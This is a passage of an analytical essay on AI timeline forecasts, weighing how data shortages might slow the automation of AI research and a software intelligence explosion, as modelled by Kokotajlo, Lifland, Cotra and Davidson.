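Apart from the first case, their overall median was four years. They thought a superhuman coder would speed up the work fivefold and a superhuman researcher 25-fold, which reduced the median for the whole stage to about four months.

In the new environments, a model might have to predict the result of an experiment before running it, or predict the most promising breakthroughs of the six months since its training data ended. Kokotajlo and Lifland admitted that reliable answers for such tasks seem very hard to find, though they thought the methods used to train the coder might work again. A fast coder can build environments sooner, but it can't find out any sooner whether a new line of research will succeed over the next six months. Dividing the whole four years by a single speed-up therefore probably underestimates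 the time needed for this feedback.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also answered a more general objection about slow tasks. If collecting data from people takes up a tenth of a project's time and AI can't speed that up, the project can apparently never go more than ten times faster. They replied that AI could make the slow task less necessary, for example by choosing better experiments, and that synthetic data would probably ease the shortage of human data. This is a good answer to the claim of a fixed limit, but they did not estimate how much human data a project would still need.

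Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two of the contributors to GATE, about r, which is the number of times AI's research ability doubles for each doubling of the total effort put into software research. If r is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more computation. Erdil and Barnett thought r was probably near or below 1 because research depends so much on data and on computation for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median was about 4. They agreed that both inputs matter, but in reply they cited only a discussion of computation.

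### Data that keeps pace with algorithms

The AI Futures Project's later model returns to effective compute but estimates the requirement from METR's trend instead of from the brain. Lifland writes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the model implicitly assumes "any data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress". This may be roughly right while people do most of the research. But once AI makes algorithms improve ten times faster, the assumption implies that data also improves ten times faster, whether the data comes from a program that checks code or from a year-long experiment.

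Lifland thought that data could hold back progress either more or less than this, and guessed that modelling it would make the forecast a bit later. His adjusted median for the full automation of coding is mid-2032, while the model gives late 2030. He made the change mainly because of possible data bottlenecks and unknown mistakes in the model, and did not say how much of the year and a half was due to data. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

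In the debate about Cotra's report, Kokotajlo wanted a version with explicit data requirements. In the 2025 post, he names data efficiency as one of the two limitations of current AI that he finds most plausible. He is unsure whether developers have closed more than a small fraction of the gap to human level, but he doubts they need to before AI research speeds up. Models could train in far more varied environments and compensate for inefficient learning by pooling the experience of every deployed agent. He expects faster research would then soon produce better ways to learn.

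### Quantity, quality and coverage

Davidson developed a similar argument in much more detail in his September 2026 essay for Forethought. He divides data shortages into three kinds:

| Shortage | What developers lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More of the data they already have | More programming exercises of the same difficulty |
| Quality | Better examples of skills the data already covers | Experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems |
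| Coverage | Data on skills that are missing | Recordings of someone building a financial spreadsheet, when the data has only finished ones |

Cotra's formula covers only the quantity of data. It gives the same number of data points whether the data is about accounting or StarCraft, and regardless of its quality.

Davidson then considers three periods. In the first, developers continue to scale up AI until it matches people at AI research. In the second, AI's own research improves software faster and faster while the amount of computation stays roughly constant, which he calls a software intelligence explosion. In the third, AI learns the other jobs in the economy.

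Davidson finds data bottlenecks plausible in the first period and thinks they could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Limited text is already reducing the benefit of larger training runs. There is plenty of code to learn from, but much less data that demonstrates good judgement about which research to do. If models continue to generalise poorly from reinforcement learning, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job. Davidson says he did not focus on this period and gives no estimate of the delay.

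The second period starts when a company's AIs would make as much research progress without people as its people would without AI. Davidson guesses that people and AIs together might supply ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour accounts for half of software progress and computation for the rest, software would improve about three times as fast (√10).

### Why he expects a slowdown but not a halt

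Davidson does not expect the quantity of data to be a problem during the intelligence explosion. Researchers can reuse the same data across experiments, and he expects better software to reduce the need for data, though not every improvement does. His stronger argument, in a footnote, is that with a fixed amount of computation, developers couldn't process orders of magnitude more data even if they had it.

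Davidson identifies a related problem that could stop the acceleration, which is that some new algorithms help only when developers also train larger models on more data. If holding training computation constant would halve the rate of progress, it would also halve the estimate of r. Kokotajlo and Lifland give Davidson's 2025 estimate of r as 1.2, and half of that is 0.6, which is too low for progress to keep accelerating. Davidson considers this very plausible but, like Epoch AI, classifies it as a computation bottleneck. His conclusion that data won't stop the explosion is therefore not a prediction that the explosion will happen.

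Data quality is harder to improve once AI surpasses people. Developers can then no longer rely on human work and expertise, so AI has to create better examples than any that exist. Davidson thinks AI can do this, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Experts already build environments around tasks they couldn't do themselves.

He argues that this would slow each step without preventing acceleration. In his example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one month to reach superintelligence. If each step took 50% longer, they would last 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second step would still be faster.

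The example depends on the delay being about the same proportion of each step. If creating data for the second step took seven times as long, that step would last seven months, and progress would no longer be accelerating. Davidson argues that neither step can draw on human data, so its absence should not slow the second step more than the first. That is reasonable, but he must assume that creating and checking ever better data does not become much harder. Past software trends can't show whether it does, because developers could still use human data at the time.

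There is also some evidence that the slowdown would be small. In many areas, developers already use data close to the best that people can produce. Davidson argues that if software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, running out of better human data may not matter much.

His coverage problem, which he calls the "paradigm tax", arises because current AI learns techniques from huge numbers of human examples. Language models process five or six orders of magnitude more tokens than a person ever does. They understand the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, and the original paper alone would not have been enough. When AI invents something to replace the transformer, no such collection will exist. AI would understand the new technique less well than the old one, and might become worse at research as a result.

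AI could write the missing examples itself, but this takes computation, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. In his summary, Davidson describes the tax as similar for every new technique. Later in the essay, he says it ends once AI can learn new techniques without a large collection of human examples. Progress could accelerate in either case, but the second version requires a large improvement in sample efficiency during the explosion.

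Davidson would be surprised if the problems with quality and coverage together made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is his judgement rather than a calculation from the arguments.

### Learning the rest of the economy's jobs

By the end of the explosion, AI would be excellent at AI research but have little data on most other jobs. With current methods, developers might need millions of examples for each job. Davidson expects that by then AI will have found a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does.

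He suggests four ways to make learning this efficient: better training methods, models that learn while they work, synthetic data based on a few real examples, and an entirely new approach to AI. He is unsure whether better training alone would be enough. He thinks models would have to build up ideas in an internal form richer than words to learn well while they work, and he considers this likely to succeed. The human brain shows that such efficient learning is possible, but not that AI researchers would find a way to do it within the explosion.

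Davidson gives better support for his claim that an algorithm developed on digital tasks would also work on other kinds of tasks. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both games. Researchers designed the transformer for text and later found that it worked for images, sound and robot control. AI companies could also develop a method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones before trying it on physical work.

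Collecting the data could then be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is roughly 2 billion seconds, or about twice what a person experiences by age 32. Cotra's short-horizon model requires a million of these 32-year lifetimes. General training might already have taught AI much of what a job requires, but the plan still depends heavily on the new algorithm. AI would take longer to learn jobs that only one person knows how to do.

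Companies might refuse to share recordings that contain their trade secrets. Davidson thinks AI companies could pay them more than the secrets are worth, or train a separate model that only the data's supplier can use. He also explains why payment might fail. Suppose three companies each earn $1 a year from the sandwich trade. If all three sell their data, the trade's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits are $5, and the holdout takes $4 because its data is now scarce. The two sellers get $1 between them, less than the $2 they earned before. When all three sell, at least one receives $3 or less and would do better by holding out.

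He still guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, because companies that refused would fall behind rivals that agreed.

### Whether efficient learning has to come first

A reader of the Forethought newsletter objected that AI research might not accelerate until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because good judgement in a fast-moving field requires learning from few examples. The reader agreed that learning algorithms generalise better than trained models, but was possibly more worried about how long it takes to collect data and deploy AI in each field.

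Davidson had considered a similar objection in a footnote. He expects people to keep doing, at first, the parts of research for which there is little data. Without human help, AI could do these parts by testing constantly and thinking much more. This would slow the work greatly, but AI's speed, knowledge and numbers could make up for it.

If the reader is right, the essay's main solution to the data problem would come too late. Developers would have to find the sample-efficient algorithm before AI could speed up their research, during the period when Davidson thinks a lack of data could cause significant delays.

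### What the essay adds to the 2023 model

Davidson's 2023 model assumes that developers have the data for every task as soon as they can afford the computation. For jobs outside AI research, the essay argues instead that AI will invent a better way to learn, after which people will need only months to record what it has to know. On this argument, AI can transform research before its training data covers work such as plumbing.

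The essay makes no comparable argument for the period before AI can do that research, and doesn't estimate how long a data shortage might extend that period. The factor of two applies only to the explosion. In Davidson's example, doubling the explosion's length would add five months, while a shortage that delayed the automation of AI research by three years would delay everything after it by three years.
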